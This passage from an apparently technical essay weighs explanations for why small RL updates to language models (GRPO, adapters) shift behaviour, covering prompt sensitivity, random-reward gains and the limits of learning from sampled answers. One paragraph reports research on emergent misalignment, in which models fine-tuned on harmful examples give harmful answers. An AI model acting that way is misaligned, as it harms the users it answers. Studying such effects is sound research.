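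A defender of the selection view can plausibly reply that thousands of harmful examples repeat one lesson, which takes few bits to specify. But then the size of the adapter depends on how many bits it takes to describe the new behavior to a particular base model, rather than on the information in the training signal. That information sets an upper limit on what training can teach, and it may be thousands of times larger than the description or, with 12.8 as the accepted answer, very close to it.

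### Competing explanations

The base model's sensitivity alone explains much of the change in behavior. A new prompt, with no training, gained 19.4 points. One opening word recovered a third of the gain on AIME, and adding "To" to the prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the gain from a trained last-layer vector. Wang's entropy term raised scores while making outputs more varied, but other researchers, cited by Wu and colleagues, reported large gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from rewarding less varied outputs. When opposite changes both help, the model probably started in a poor state that many kinds of change can improve. This explanation is strongest for the Qwen2.5-Math models and weaker for Llama, where training on one problem or with random rewards achieved little.

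Shared directions explain why a small change can spread widely. Pretraining covers careful solutions in every subject, so a network may represent care, or harmfulness, in one direction that many topics share. An adapter that moves the network along that direction affects all of those topics. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They extracted a direction from one misaligned model and used it to suppress harmful answers in others trained on different data. The steering vectors that carried over from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its general-purpose relative also fit this explanation. But a shared direction explains only why a small update can be enough, and training still has to find that update.

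Optimizer effects can change a model's behavior without any useful signal. Clipping, the entropy term and the learning rate all change which habits grow stronger, and the prompt also affects the outcome. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a mathematics instruction influenced random-reward training in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2. These effects are a good explanation for the random-reward gains and for the late gains from one training problem. They do not explain the results on the new arithmetic problems, where random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

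The three explanations are compatible with one another and with selection. No experiment has yet separated them by training the same small adapter on a single model with correct rewards, random rewards and supervised examples of the same behavior, then testing each version on uncontaminated problems, so their relative weight is still a matter of judgment. Sensitivity probably accounts for the largest part of the big gains on Qwen2.5-Math, and informative rewards for most of the smaller gains on hard or new problems.

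### Where selection should fail

The selection view predicts that rewards can't teach facts or skills that never appear in the model's samples. How rare a behavior can be and still get rewarded depends on whether it is useful across problems. In the MATH run, a habit useful on every problem could appear in any of 320,000 answers, so it would probably appear at least once even at a rarity of about 18 bits. A fact relevant to one problem could appear only in that problem's 32 answers, so it would usually go unrewarded if it were rarer than about 5 bits. This is why GRPO could not learn the planted eight-digit secrets, although the adapter had ample room for them.

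*Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes applying GRPO directly to a base model for a programming language with little training text. Most of the programs contained syntax errors, none passed a test, and the advantages within each group were close to zero. SFT taught the model the grammar, which it would hardly ever have found by sampling. The model then wrote programs that compiled and ran, even when their output was wrong. Some passed more tests than others, so GRPO could improve the model.

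Rajani and colleagues ran into the same limit in mathematics. Many questions in their first dataset were olympiad-level, and OLMo-2 could not solve them. Training became reliable only after they switched to an easier subset.

Medical coding requires both a skill and knowledge of many facts. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studied the assignment of hospital stays to diagnosis-related groups, the categories hospitals use for billing, and divided 46,758 cases between SFT and GRPO in different proportions. GRPO always improved accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of cases the model got right at least once in eight attempts. Final accuracy depended largely on the SFT model that GRPO started from, and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of supervised examples. The supervised examples taught the model which codes to consider, and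 GRPO made it more consistent at choosing codes it already considered.
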